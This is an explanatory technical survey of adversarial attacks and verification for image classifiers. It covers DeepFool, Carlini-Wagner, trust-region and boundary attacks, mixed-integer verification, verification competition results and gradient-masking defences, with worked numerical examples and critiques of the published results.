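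On the two-pixel classifier of the earlier sections, whose margin is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.4, DeepFool takes one L-infinity step of 0.1 and returns a perturbation of 0.102, almost exactly the minimum. On deep networks it usually took fewer than three steps, but a step can overshoot if the gradient changes along the way. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and at first falls by 1 per unit of distance, so that the boundary appears to be 0.3 away. If the margin falls three times as fast beyond a distance of 0.05, the boundary is at 0.133. DeepFool moves the full 0.3 and stops because the label has changed, so its perturbation is more than twice as large as necessary. A shorter first step would have revealed the steeper slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their attack is greedy and may miss the minimum.

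Carlini and Wagner combined the size of the perturbation and the logit margin in a single quantity, which they minimised by gradient descent. For L2 and a classifier with two classes, it is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( f(x + δ), 0 )

where f is the logit margin and c is a positive constant. With more classes, their attack aims at one chosen class, and f becomes the highest other logit minus the logit of that class. Attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the smallest perturbation gives the nearest wrong label. To keep the pixel values valid, they wrote each altered value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w.

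The constant c determines how much distance the attack trades for a lower margin. On the two-pixel classifier, any c below 0.12 leaves the image short of the boundary, because the squared distance starts to grow faster than the second term falls. From 0.12 upwards, the minimum lies on the boundary, at the true L2 distance of 0.134. For a deep network, the right c differs from image to image, and if c is too large, distance has no effect on the first steps. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that works. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c per image with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations, although 1,000 steps usually came close to the optimum.

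The extra computation produced much smaller perturbations. The average L2 perturbation was 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85 for DeepFool, and 0.32 on an ImageNet network, against 0.91. Of the seven functions compared for the second term, the best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst, cross-entropy loss. The gradient of cross-entropy loss is tiny near a correctly classified image and grows rapidly further away, so no single value of c works for the whole search. The trust-region attack also works on logits.

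### The algorithm

Trust-region methods are general optimisation algorithms, decades older than attacks on neural networks. They approximate a complicated function with a simple one around the current point, then take the step that most improves the approximation within a limited distance, called the trust-region radius. They then compare the predicted change with the actual one and adjust the radius. Yao and colleagues applied this idea to the logit margin.

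The attack starts by choosing a rival class with DeepFool's rule, which divides each margin by the length of its gradient and picks the class with the smallest result. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 2 and another by 3, and the gradients of these margins have lengths 4 and 10. The linearised distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the second rival is nearer although its margin is larger. The trust-region attack makes this choice only once, whereas DeepFool repeats it at every step.

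With f for the margin over the chosen rival and r for the radius, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Compute f and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Among all steps Δ of size at most r, take the one with the lowest predicted change, g·Δ.
3. Add Δ to the image and clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
4. Run the network on the new image, and stop if it gives a wrong label.
5. Otherwise, divide the actual change in f by the predicted change.
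6. If this ratio is above 0.9, multiply r by a constant η greater than 1, up to a set maximum. If it is below 0.5, divide r by η, down to a set minimum. Otherwise leave r alone. Return to step 1.

If the attack predicts that the margin will fall by 0.20 and it falls by 0.19, the ratio is 0.95 and the radius grows. A fall of 0.14 gives a ratio of 0.7 and leaves the radius unchanged, and a fall of 0.06 gives 0.3 and shrinks it. Calculating the ratio takes almost no extra computation, because the attack has to compute the new logits anyway to check whether the label has changed. A textbook trust-region method would also undo a step with a very poor ratio, but this attack keeps every step, even one that raises the margin.

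The algorithm box in the paper has two slips, which the steps above correct. In the ratio, both terms in the numerator use the new image, so they cancel and the ratio is always zero, though the running text gives the correct formula. The lower limit on the radius uses a minimum where it needs a maximum, so any reduction would take the radius to its lower limit or below. Together, the two slips would shrink the radius after every step. On the two-pixel classifier, with a starting radius of 0.03 and η = 2, the steps would add up to less than 0.06 and never reach the boundary at 0.1. Yao and colleagues brought every network below 0.1% accuracy, so their experiments almost certainly used a correct version. The main equation in the running text maximises the predicted change in the margin when it should minimise it, as the algorithm box does.

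They also tested a simpler variant that keeps r at a small fixed value and skips steps 5 and 6.

### The step within the radius

Step 2 has an exact solution for both norms. For L2, g·Δ equals the length of g times the length of Δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is lowest when Δ has the full length r and points directly against the gradient:

Δ = −r · g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted change of −r‖g‖₂

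For L-infinity, as in the fast gradient sign method, every pixel value changes by the full amount, here r, against the sign of its gradient:

Δ = −r · sign(g), with a predicted change of −r‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g.

Like PGD, the L-infinity trust-region attack changes every pixel value by the same amount in each step, according to the sign of a gradient. With two classes, the signs agree for both attacks because the cross-entropy loss rises as the margin falls. With more classes they can differ, because the cross-entropy gradient mixes all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, while the trust-region attack follows the margin over one wrong class. PGD has a fixed step size and projects the image back into the budget after each step. The trust-region attack adjusts its step size and has no budget, so it only clips pixel values to the valid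 range. It starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby, and it stops as soon as the label changes, whereas standard PGD keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps.

### Why ReLU networks need no second derivatives

The general form of the attack uses a quadratic approximation, which adds ½ Δ·HΔ to the prediction. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin with respect to the pixel values. This term is zero in most image classifiers because they apply ReLU between layers, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no number inside the network changes sign, the network up to the logits is a chain of linear operations, so each logit is a linear function of the image. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it is also linear and its second derivatives are zero.

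This holds for the margin but not for the loss. For the two-pixel image, the Hessian of the margin is zero, while the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has entries of 0.98, 0.49 and 0.24, because softmax and the logarithm are curved. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives a general formula for the loss Hessian from the same local linearity of the logits. Yao and colleagues support their statement that the Hessian vanishes by citing a theorem from an earlier paper by Yao, Gholami and colleagues, *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018). But that theorem concerns the loss, and establishes that the loss Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss never curves downwards within a linear region. The conclusion about the margin is still correct, since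 it follows from the linearity of the logits.

The linear prediction can be wrong even when the Hessian is zero, because a step can move the image into a region where different ReLUs are active and the gradient is different. Apart from rounding, these crossings and the clipping of pixel values are the only reasons the ratio differs from 1 in a ReLU network. The radius therefore adapts to the extent of the current linear region, or of a similar one next to it.

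### Overshooting and missed minima

On the two-pixel classifier, the linear prediction is exact, so the ratio is always 1 and the adaptive radius grows after every step. The table shows two L-infinity runs from the image (0.6, 0.5), one with a radius that starts at 0.03 and doubles after each step, and one with the radius fixed at 0.03.

| Step | Doubling radius: change per pixel | Margin | Fixed radius: change per pixel | Margin |
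|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | stopped | | 0.12 | −0.06 |

A change of 0.1 per pixel is enough to reach the boundary. The attack with a fixed radius overshoots this by 20%, and the attack with an adaptive radius produces a perturbation more than twice as large as necessary. After two steps, the adaptive attack is only 0.01 from the boundary, but it then takes a step of 0.12 because its last prediction was accurate. An accurate prediction shows that the approximation can be trusted over a long step, but here a step of 0.01 would have reached the boundary.

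A smaller starting radius gives limited protection against overshoot because the radius can grow quickly. If it starts at 0.001 and doubles at each step, the total change goes from 0.063 after six steps to 0.127 after seven. An upper limit on the radius protects better, since on a linear classifier the overshoot can't exceed the last step. A binary search between the last two images would nearly eliminate the overshoot. In the doubling example, five extra forward passes would locate the boundary to within 0.004. The published algorithm doesn't include this search.

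Even infinitely small steps would not guarantee a minimum, because the gradient at the original image may point away from the nearest boundary. Suppose two pixel values change by a and b, and the margin is

0.3 − a − 10 · max( b − 0.05, 0 )

Changing the second pixel, b, has no effect until the change exceeds 0.05, after which the effect is very large. The gradient with respect to b is zero at the original image, so an L2 attack changes only the first pixel and needs a total change of 0.3, although changing b by 0.08 would have been enough. The attack can't detect this problem from the ratio of actual to predicted change, which is 1 throughout. DeepFool also changes only the first pixel, and does so in one step.

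### Average and worst-case perturbations

Yao and colleagues ran the attacks on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They reported relative perturbations, both as an average and as the largest value that any correctly classified image needed. These are their L2 results on ImageNet, with the average first and the worst case second:

| Network | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive radius | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
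|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.17% / 2.5% | 0.18% / 3.3% | 0.31% / 1.8% | 0.20% / 4.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.12% / 1.2% | 0.12% / 3.8% | 0.16% / 1.1% | 0.14% / 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.13% / 1.5% | 0.14% / 2.3% | 0.19% / 1.1% | 0.17% / 3.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.12% / 1.3% | 0.13% / 1.7% | 0.20% / 1.5% | 0.15% / 2.5% |

The trust-region attack has the lowest average perturbation on every network, while Carlini-Wagner has the lowest worst case on three of the four. Carlini-Wagner's averages are higher than DeepFool's on all four networks, which is odd because Carlini and Wagner measured their own perturbations at about a third of DeepFool's on ImageNet. Yao and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack from Foolbox, an open-source library, and describe the attack as very sensitive to its settings. The most likely explanation is that the settings were poor for these networks, in which case Carlini-Wagner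 can find smaller perturbations than the table shows.

On CIFAR-10, the trust-region attack is comparable to Carlini-Wagner but not better. For a wide residual network, the average L2 perturbation was 0.66% with Carlini-Wagner, 0.72% with the adaptive trust-region attack and 0.89% with DeepFool. Carlini-Wagner was equal or slightly better on the other three networks.

The two trust-region variants have almost the same averages, but on VGG-16 the worst case is 3.8% with the adaptive radius and 1.2% with the fixed one. Overshooting, as in the two-pixel example, would produce this pattern, because a radius that has grown for many steps does the most harm on the few images that need a long search. Yao and colleagues attribute the adaptive version's slightly weaker results to loose thresholds, which they left at their defaults, whereas they tuned the fixed radius by hand. The worst case is also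 noisy because it depends on a single image out of thousands.

The L-infinity experiments compared the trust-region attack with DeepFool and an iterative fast gradient sign method without a perturbation budget. This sign method is close to PGD without the projection and random start. On ResNet-50, the average perturbation was 0.18% with the sign method, 0.13% with DeepFool and 0.11% with either trust-region variant. The sign method and the trust-region attack take steps of the same form, so the difference in their results must come from their loss functions and step sizes.

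### Speed

On ResNet-50, the trust-region attack took an average of 1.02 seconds per image, compared with 27.04 seconds for Carlini-Wagner on the same graphics processor. It was 37.5 times faster than Carlini-Wagner on VGG-16, about 15 times faster on AlexNet, and up to 14.5 times faster on CIFAR-10. The abstract reports the ResNet-50 timing alongside a perturbation of at most 1.5%, which is the worst case for the hand-tuned fixed radius. The adaptive version, which needs no tuning, had worst cases of 2.3% for L2 and 2.7% for L-infinity. It was also slightly slower than the fixed version on CIFAR-10, although adapting the radius was partly meant to save time.

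Carlini and Wagner had declined to publish exact running times because such comparisons can mislead. They made their own L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by attacking hundreds of images at once. The time also depends on how many values of c and how many steps the user allows. The factor of 26 therefore applies to one implementation with one set of settings, but there is little doubt that the trust-region attack is faster, since it has no constant to search for and stops at the first wrong label. Counting passes through the network, as Cinà and colleagues later did for other attacks, gives a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. The example commands in the published code, *TRAttack*, set limits of 2,000 steps for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

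In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) used the trust-region attack instead of Carlini-Wagner because Carlini-Wagner took about an hour to produce 300 adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is even faster, so it remains an option when larger perturbations are acceptable.

Yao and colleagues also tried the attack in adversarial training, where speed matters most, though they present this test only as an illustration. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 87.79% accuracy with trust-region examples and 84.32% with fast gradient sign examples, compared with 83.50% for ordinary training. These accuracies are for unaltered images, so they do not show whether the network became more robust. The ordinary network also trained with much smaller batches of images.

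### The hardest class

An attack may make a classifier mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist more easily than for a car. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a second test, targeting the class with the largest linearised distance instead of the smallest. For ImageNet, they chose only from the 100 classes that the network ranked highest. They gave DeepFool the same target classes.

| L2 attack on the hardest class | DeepFool | Trust region, fixed radius | Trust region, adaptive radius |
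|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 1.71% / 8.01% | 0.99% / 4.76% | 0.99% / 4.90% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 1.80% / 8.74% | 1.05% / 6.23% | 1.08% / 6.23% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.45% / 5.4% | 0.27% / 3.6% | 0.27% / 3.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.52% / 5.8% | 0.31% / 4.2% | 0.31% / 4.2% |

DeepFool's average perturbations are about 1.7 times as large as the trust-region attack's here, compared with 1.2 times for the nearest class on the wide residual network. This fits the reason for limiting the step, because the boundary is further away here and a linear prediction that extends all the way to it goes wrong more often. The paper's text also reports a 3.9-fold improvement in the worst case on the wide residual network, but the figures in its table, 8.74% and 6.23%, give a factor of 1.4.

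### Using second derivatives

To test the quadratic version, Yao and colleagues needed networks with a curved margin, so they replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape. The best step within the radius then has no simple formula, because the margin can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They approximated the step with the Lanczos algorithm, which uses only Hessian-vector products, not the full matrix. Each product requires further passes through the network.

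The accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks was recorded after each step of the attack, with the trust-region radius fixed at 1. Before the attack, the fully connected network classified 62.4% of images correctly, and the Swish version of AlexNet classified 76.6% correctly.

| Steps | Fully connected, first-order | Fully connected, second-order | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
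| 1 | 47.63% | 47.84% | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 2 | 33.70% | 33.37% | 28.17% | 26.97% |
| 3 | 22.24% | 21.49% | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 5 | 8.13% | 7.39% | 2.61% | 1.79% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.46% | 0.44% |

The second-order attack did better in every case except the first step on the fully connected network, but never by more than 1.7 points, and the difference had almost vanished after ten steps. These results compare the attacks at equal numbers of steps. Since each second-order step requires several times as much computation, an attacker with limited time would probably do better to take more first-order steps.

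### Defended networks and the boundary attack

All the networks in the main comparisons were undefended, and the attacks needed only tiny changes to fool them. The average L-infinity perturbation on the wide CIFAR-10 network was 0.54%, or at most about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale. By contrast, the adversarially trained MIT network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under PGD at a budget of 8. A linear approximation has to hold over a much longer distance on an adversarially trained network. It may also fail entirely if the defence makes the gradient near the original image useless, as the second pixel did in the example above. The results therefore show that the attack is efficient on ordinary networks, but they are weak evidence of how well it measures a defence.

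A second trust-region attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, avoids some of these difficulties. It starts from the image in the dataset nearest the original that the network labels differently, and finds the boundary between the two with a binary search of up to ten steps. It then moves along the boundary towards the original. Each step minimises the distance to the original while keeping the pixel values valid, the linearised margin at zero, and the step no longer than the trust region's radius.

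In both attacks, the radius limits how far to rely on a linear approximation. But Yao and colleagues' attack minimises the margin and stops when the label changes, so its objective does not include distance from the original image. The attack of Brendel and colleagues already has a boundary point and uses its steps to reduce that distance. It also computes its gradients at the boundary, where they are more likely to be informative than at an image that the network classifies with high confidence.

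In the example with the hidden second pixel, a run that starts from an image with a large change to that pixel follows the boundary to the true minimum of about 0.08. A run that starts with a change to only the first pixel stops at 0.3, because every small move along the boundary increases the distance. So this attack doesn't guarantee the true minimum either, but starting from different images may let it find boundaries that can't be detected from the original image.

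Brendel and colleagues tested the boundary attack on five defended networks and an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 images for each and tuning the settings of every attack. On the MIT group's MNIST network, its median L2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini-Wagner. At an L-infinity budget of 0.33, the same network kept 60.1% accuracy under PGD and 49.1% under the boundary attack. On the MIT CIFAR-10 network, the attacks performed almost equally, with medians of 0.72 and 0.75 and accuracies of 57.0% and 57.1% at a budget of 0.03. The gap on MNIST supports the earlier suspicion that the thresholds in that network's first layer make adversarial examples hard to find with attacks that start at the original image.

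The boundary attack usually came close to its final L2 result within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred steps. Making the radius 100 times larger or smaller than the best value weakened the boundary attack by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in step size weakened Carlini-Wagner by almost 50%. Brendel and colleagues did not compare their attack with Yao and colleagues' attack. Cinà and colleagues later found that the original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack crashes unless it has a misclassified starting image for every picture in the batch. They also found that the Foolbox version fooled CIFAR-10 networks on only 43% of images under L-infinity, although an attack without a budget should always succeed.

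## Checking attacks against exact answers on small networks

Comparing two attacks shows which is stronger, but not how far both fall short of the best possible attack. On small networks, researchers can measure this with a verifier. This program takes a network, an image and a perturbation budget, and either finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the label or proves that none exists. Running the verifier in a binary search over budgets gives the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

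A complete verifier analyses the network's exact behaviour and, given unlimited time, would determine whether each image is robust. An incomplete verifier uses a looser estimate of what the network can output, which makes it faster but leaves it unable to prove that some robust images are robust. In practice, complete verifiers also run with a time limit, so some images end up with neither an adversarial example nor a proof. Robust accuracy then lies between the share of images with a proof and the share that are either proved robust or undecided.

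### One ReLU as a set of linear constraints

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Convolutions and fully connected layers are already linear, and an L-infinity budget restricts each pixel value to an interval. ReLUs are harder to encode because they are not linear.

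Suppose a ReLU receives z and outputs h = max(z, 0), and that z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for every image within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable s, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·s,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s is 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If s is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. So s indicates whether the ReLU is off or on, and h equals the ReLU's output in both cases.

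The example with the hidden second pixel from the previous section contains one ReLU. Its margin is 0.3 − a − 10·max(b − 0.05, 0), where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. With an L-infinity budget of 0.08, the ReLU's input lies between −0.13 and 0.03. If s is 0, the margin can fall only to 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22. If s is 1, the ReLU's output h can reach 0.03 and the margin can fall to −0.08, so the verifier returns an adversarial example in which both pixels change by 0.08. A binary search on the budget would find the smallest adversarial example at a budget of 0.073. With a budget of 0.04, the ReLU's input is always negative, so the program doesn't need s and the margin cannot fall below 0.26.

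### Why the uncertain units set the cost

A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the budget behaves like a linear function. Each of the other ReLUs needs its own binary variable s and doubles the number of on-off combinations, so 20 uncertain units give about a million. Solvers avoid trying most of these combinations by first letting every s take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. If this looser problem has no solution with a wrong label, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver fixes one s at 0, then at 1, and repeats the test each time. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain units.

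Good values of l and u therefore save a lot of time. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough values by adding up the extremes of each layer's inputs, then use slower methods only on units whose sign is still uncertain. On one MNIST network, the average time per digit rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes when they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit.

The total number of ReLUs matters less than one might expect. The table shows averages for MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. Certified training, in the first column, lowers a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss.

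| Network | ReLUs | Uncertain ReLUs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, another form of certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. Before the main search began, the verifier could rule out almost seven classes per image on the large convolutional network but none on the smallest.

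### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

For each of five MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined which of the 10,000 test digits could be misclassified under a perturbation within the budget. These results gave the first exact robust accuracies for MNIST classifiers under L-infinity perturbations. Four of the networks have the small convolutional design and were trained with a certified method, each for its own budget. The fifth has two layers of 200 units and was trained with PGD. The last column below gives the fraction of vulnerable digits for which only the verifier found a successful perturbation. A digit is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but misclassifies it under some perturbation within the budget.

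| Training | Budget | Error on unaltered digits | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable digits PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

At a budget of 0.1, the error rate measured with PGD is within one percentage point of the exact error rate. At 0.4, it is almost ten points too low, and PGD fails to find adversarial examples for more than two in five of the digits that have one.

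PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest adversarial perturbation was much smaller than the budget, and it failed more often as that size approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the random start. PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and few points qualify when the smallest perturbation is only slightly smaller than the budget. In the one-ReLU example, PGD has to start with b above 0.05, because below that the gradient with respect to b is zero. This happens in 19% of random starts with a budget of 0.08 and in 33% with a budget of 0.15.

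The analysis of the misses used one random start per digit, so restarts would probably have succeeded on some of them. In the example, at a budget of 0.08, at least one of 20 restarts succeeds 98% of the time. The rate is this high because only one pixel has to start beyond a threshold. If ten pixels all had to, a random start would succeed about once in 19 million attempts.

On CIFAR-10, PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable, about the same as on MNIST at the middle budgets. The test used a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs and a budget of 8/255. The network's error was 76.5% under PGD, while the exact figure is between 77.3% and 77.6%, with 0.31% of images undecided. The gap is small because the network already misclassified 72.9% of unaltered images, which left few for PGD to fool.

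### How far an iterative attack ends from the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of error rates. They used a very small MNIST network, with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy, and a copy adversarially trained with PGD. They tried to turn each of ten digits into all nine other classes, for 90 searches per network. The Carlini-Wagner attack supplied a first adversarial example, and Reluplex, a complete verifier, then narrowed down the true minimum distance to within 0.001.

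On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 L-infinity searches. In these, the average perturbation was 0.042 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.038 at the true minimum. On the network with PGD training, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. On both networks, the true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's result. In the 52 unfinished searches on the ordinary network, the attack's perturbations were larger, averaging about 0.08. The 11.6% therefore comes from the easier cases, and the attack's error on the others is unknown.

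Some individual errors were much larger. In many searches the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, and for one digit 9 on the network with PGD training the difference ranged from 21% to 47% across the target classes. The gradient at the original image pointed away from the best adversarial example, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. A small step towards the true minimum was enough to put the attack on a path to it, but small random steps did not help much.

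Carlini and colleagues took the 12% figure as support for the MIT group's conjecture that first-order attacks are universal. That seems generous given PGD's record at a budget of 0.4, although the two studies don't contradict each other. If an attack's distances are all 13% too large (equivalent to an 11.6% reduction), it misses an image at a budget of 0.1 only when the true distance is between 0.088 and 0.1. The number of such images depends on the network. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one could train a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

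The study is better evidence about PGD training itself. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the training raised the average minimum distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these are proven minima, no future attack can find closer adversarial examples. The distance fell in seven of the 35, by an average of 12.8%. The Carlini-Wagner attack came about equally close to the minimum on both networks, so there was no sign that the training had merely made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

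### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, largely by using graphics processors to compute bounds and splitting only the ReLUs that matter most. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. However, most of these cases do not involve photographs, and almost a third come from one small sentence classifier.

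The image classifiers were harder. The table gives the best result on each set of cases. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Networks | Cases | Adversarial example found | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | 33 | 127 | 20% |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 200 | 39 | 139 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 200 | 0 | 123 | 38% |
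| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training | 60 | 11 | 27 | 37% |

The transformer row leaves out a tool called ACT. ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, but the organisers penalised ten of its verdicts on other problems. The transformer set also excludes images for which PGD could fool the network in 1,000 restarts, so a false claim of robustness there would probably go unnoticed. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong verdict or a missing adversarial example. A reported proof can therefore be wrong if the verifier's code has a bug.

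The undecided shares in the table are higher than they would be on ordinary test images, because the designers left out images that a fast method could prove robust and chose the last 60 cases partly for their difficulty. Before choosing those 60, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided, or 5%. The share was 1.3% on two CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and 14.3% on a wider network at 2/255. α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% of the images robust on the wider network, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

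SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries a quick proof. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 adversarial examples, as many as any other tool, and on TinyImageNet it found 35, against a best of 39. On the 60 hard cases it found 11, which also tied for the most. PGD did well here, but these comparisons include only adversarial examples that some tool found, and others may exist. If every undecided CIFAR-100 image were vulnerable, the total would be 73 and PGD would have found fewer than half.

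PGD did much worse on a set of 60 artificial problems, some of which contain adversarial examples planted where PGD is unlikely to find them. SuperSimple found none of the planted examples and α,β-CROWN found 45. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but the results show that a PGD attack can fail completely on networks where a verifier can find adversarial examples.

### Larger networks and the trust-region attack

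The networks with exact answers are not a representative sample. Certified training leaves most ReLUs unable to change state within the perturbation budget. This helps the attacker as well as the verifier, because the gradient stays nearly constant and a signed step goes in the right direction. When many ReLUs can change state, the verifier runs out of time and the gradient is also more likely to point PGD in the wrong direction. For the 500-unit MNIST network in the first table, the error was 11.5% under PGD, but the exact value is between 14.4% and 30.8%, so PGD missed between about 3 and 19 percentage points.

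Carlini and colleagues found the network with PGD training easier to verify than the ordinary one. About as many ReLUs changed state between an image and its adversarial example in both networks, but the perturbations were roughly four times as large on the network with PGD training. Fewer ReLUs therefore changed state per unit of distance, as this explanation predicts, although the similar totals seem to count against it.

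Verifiers can sometimes settle cases on large networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 competition cases on an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, though some of those cases allow changes to only a single pixel. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says the mixed-integer approach takes too much computation to be practical on large networks with ordinary training. Incomplete verifiers can't replace it, because even on small ordinary MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best L-infinity distance such verifiers guaranteed was less than half the true one. As a reference point for large networks, researchers therefore usually compare each attack with the best result of many others.

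Neither of the two 2017 studies covers the trust-region attack, which Yao and colleagues published in 2018. Testing it would be straightforward, since the distance it returns for each image can be compared with the true minimum from a verifier. Some of the errors would probably be large, because the attack misses the nearest boundary in the one-ReLU example, and the Carlini-Wagner attack also missed the nearest boundary on real digits.

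## Defences that resisted PGD without being robust

On the small networks that verifiers can analyse, PGD misses some adversarial examples because the gradient sometimes points the wrong way. A defence can make PGD fail completely by making the gradient zero. Suppose the two-pixel classifier, whose margin is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.4, first rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1. The image (0.6, 0.5) and every image less than 0.05 away from it then have a margin of 0.3, so the gradient there is zero. PGD never moves if it starts from the clean image, and the L2 trust-region attack can't take a step because it would have to divide by the gradient's length. But an attacker with a budget of 0.16 can submit (0.44, 0.34), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3) and has a margin of −0.3, so the classifier mislabels it.

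A random start hardly helps, because PGD stays at whichever point it starts from and only about 3% of the points within that budget have the wrong label. The rounding does slightly alter the smallest change that fools the classifier, which grows from 0.1 to 0.15 for this image and shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 for the image (0.46, 0.54). A tester who ran PGD from the clean image would record both images as robust at any budget.

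This is gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design necessarily causes it, and distinguished three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation such as rounding or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
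- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random each time they run. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use against the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into a network many times. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so if each is 0.5, fifty rounds shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

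*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking even in fully differentiable models.

### Recovering a useful gradient

An attacker who knows how the defence works can often get around the masking. Researchers call an attack designed for a particular defence adaptive.

Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients by replacing the operation that causes them with a smooth one, but only when computing the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Rounding to the nearest 0.1 never moves a value by more than 0.05, so in the two-pixel example the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. PGD then lowers both pixels at every step. With steps of 0.04, the margin is 0.3 after the first step, zero after the second and third, and −0.3 after the fourth, at (0.44, 0.34). The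 forward pass still has to include the rounding. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the operation in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

An attacker can also estimate the slope without gradients. Raising the first pixel of the clean image by 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5, and lowering it by 0.1 gives a margin of 0.1. The margin changes by 0.4 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 2, which is the true coefficient. Doing this for every value in a CIFAR-10 picture takes 6,144 forward passes, though practical attacks need fewer because they change many values at once in random directions.

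An attacker facing a randomised defence averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it with only a single gradient step.

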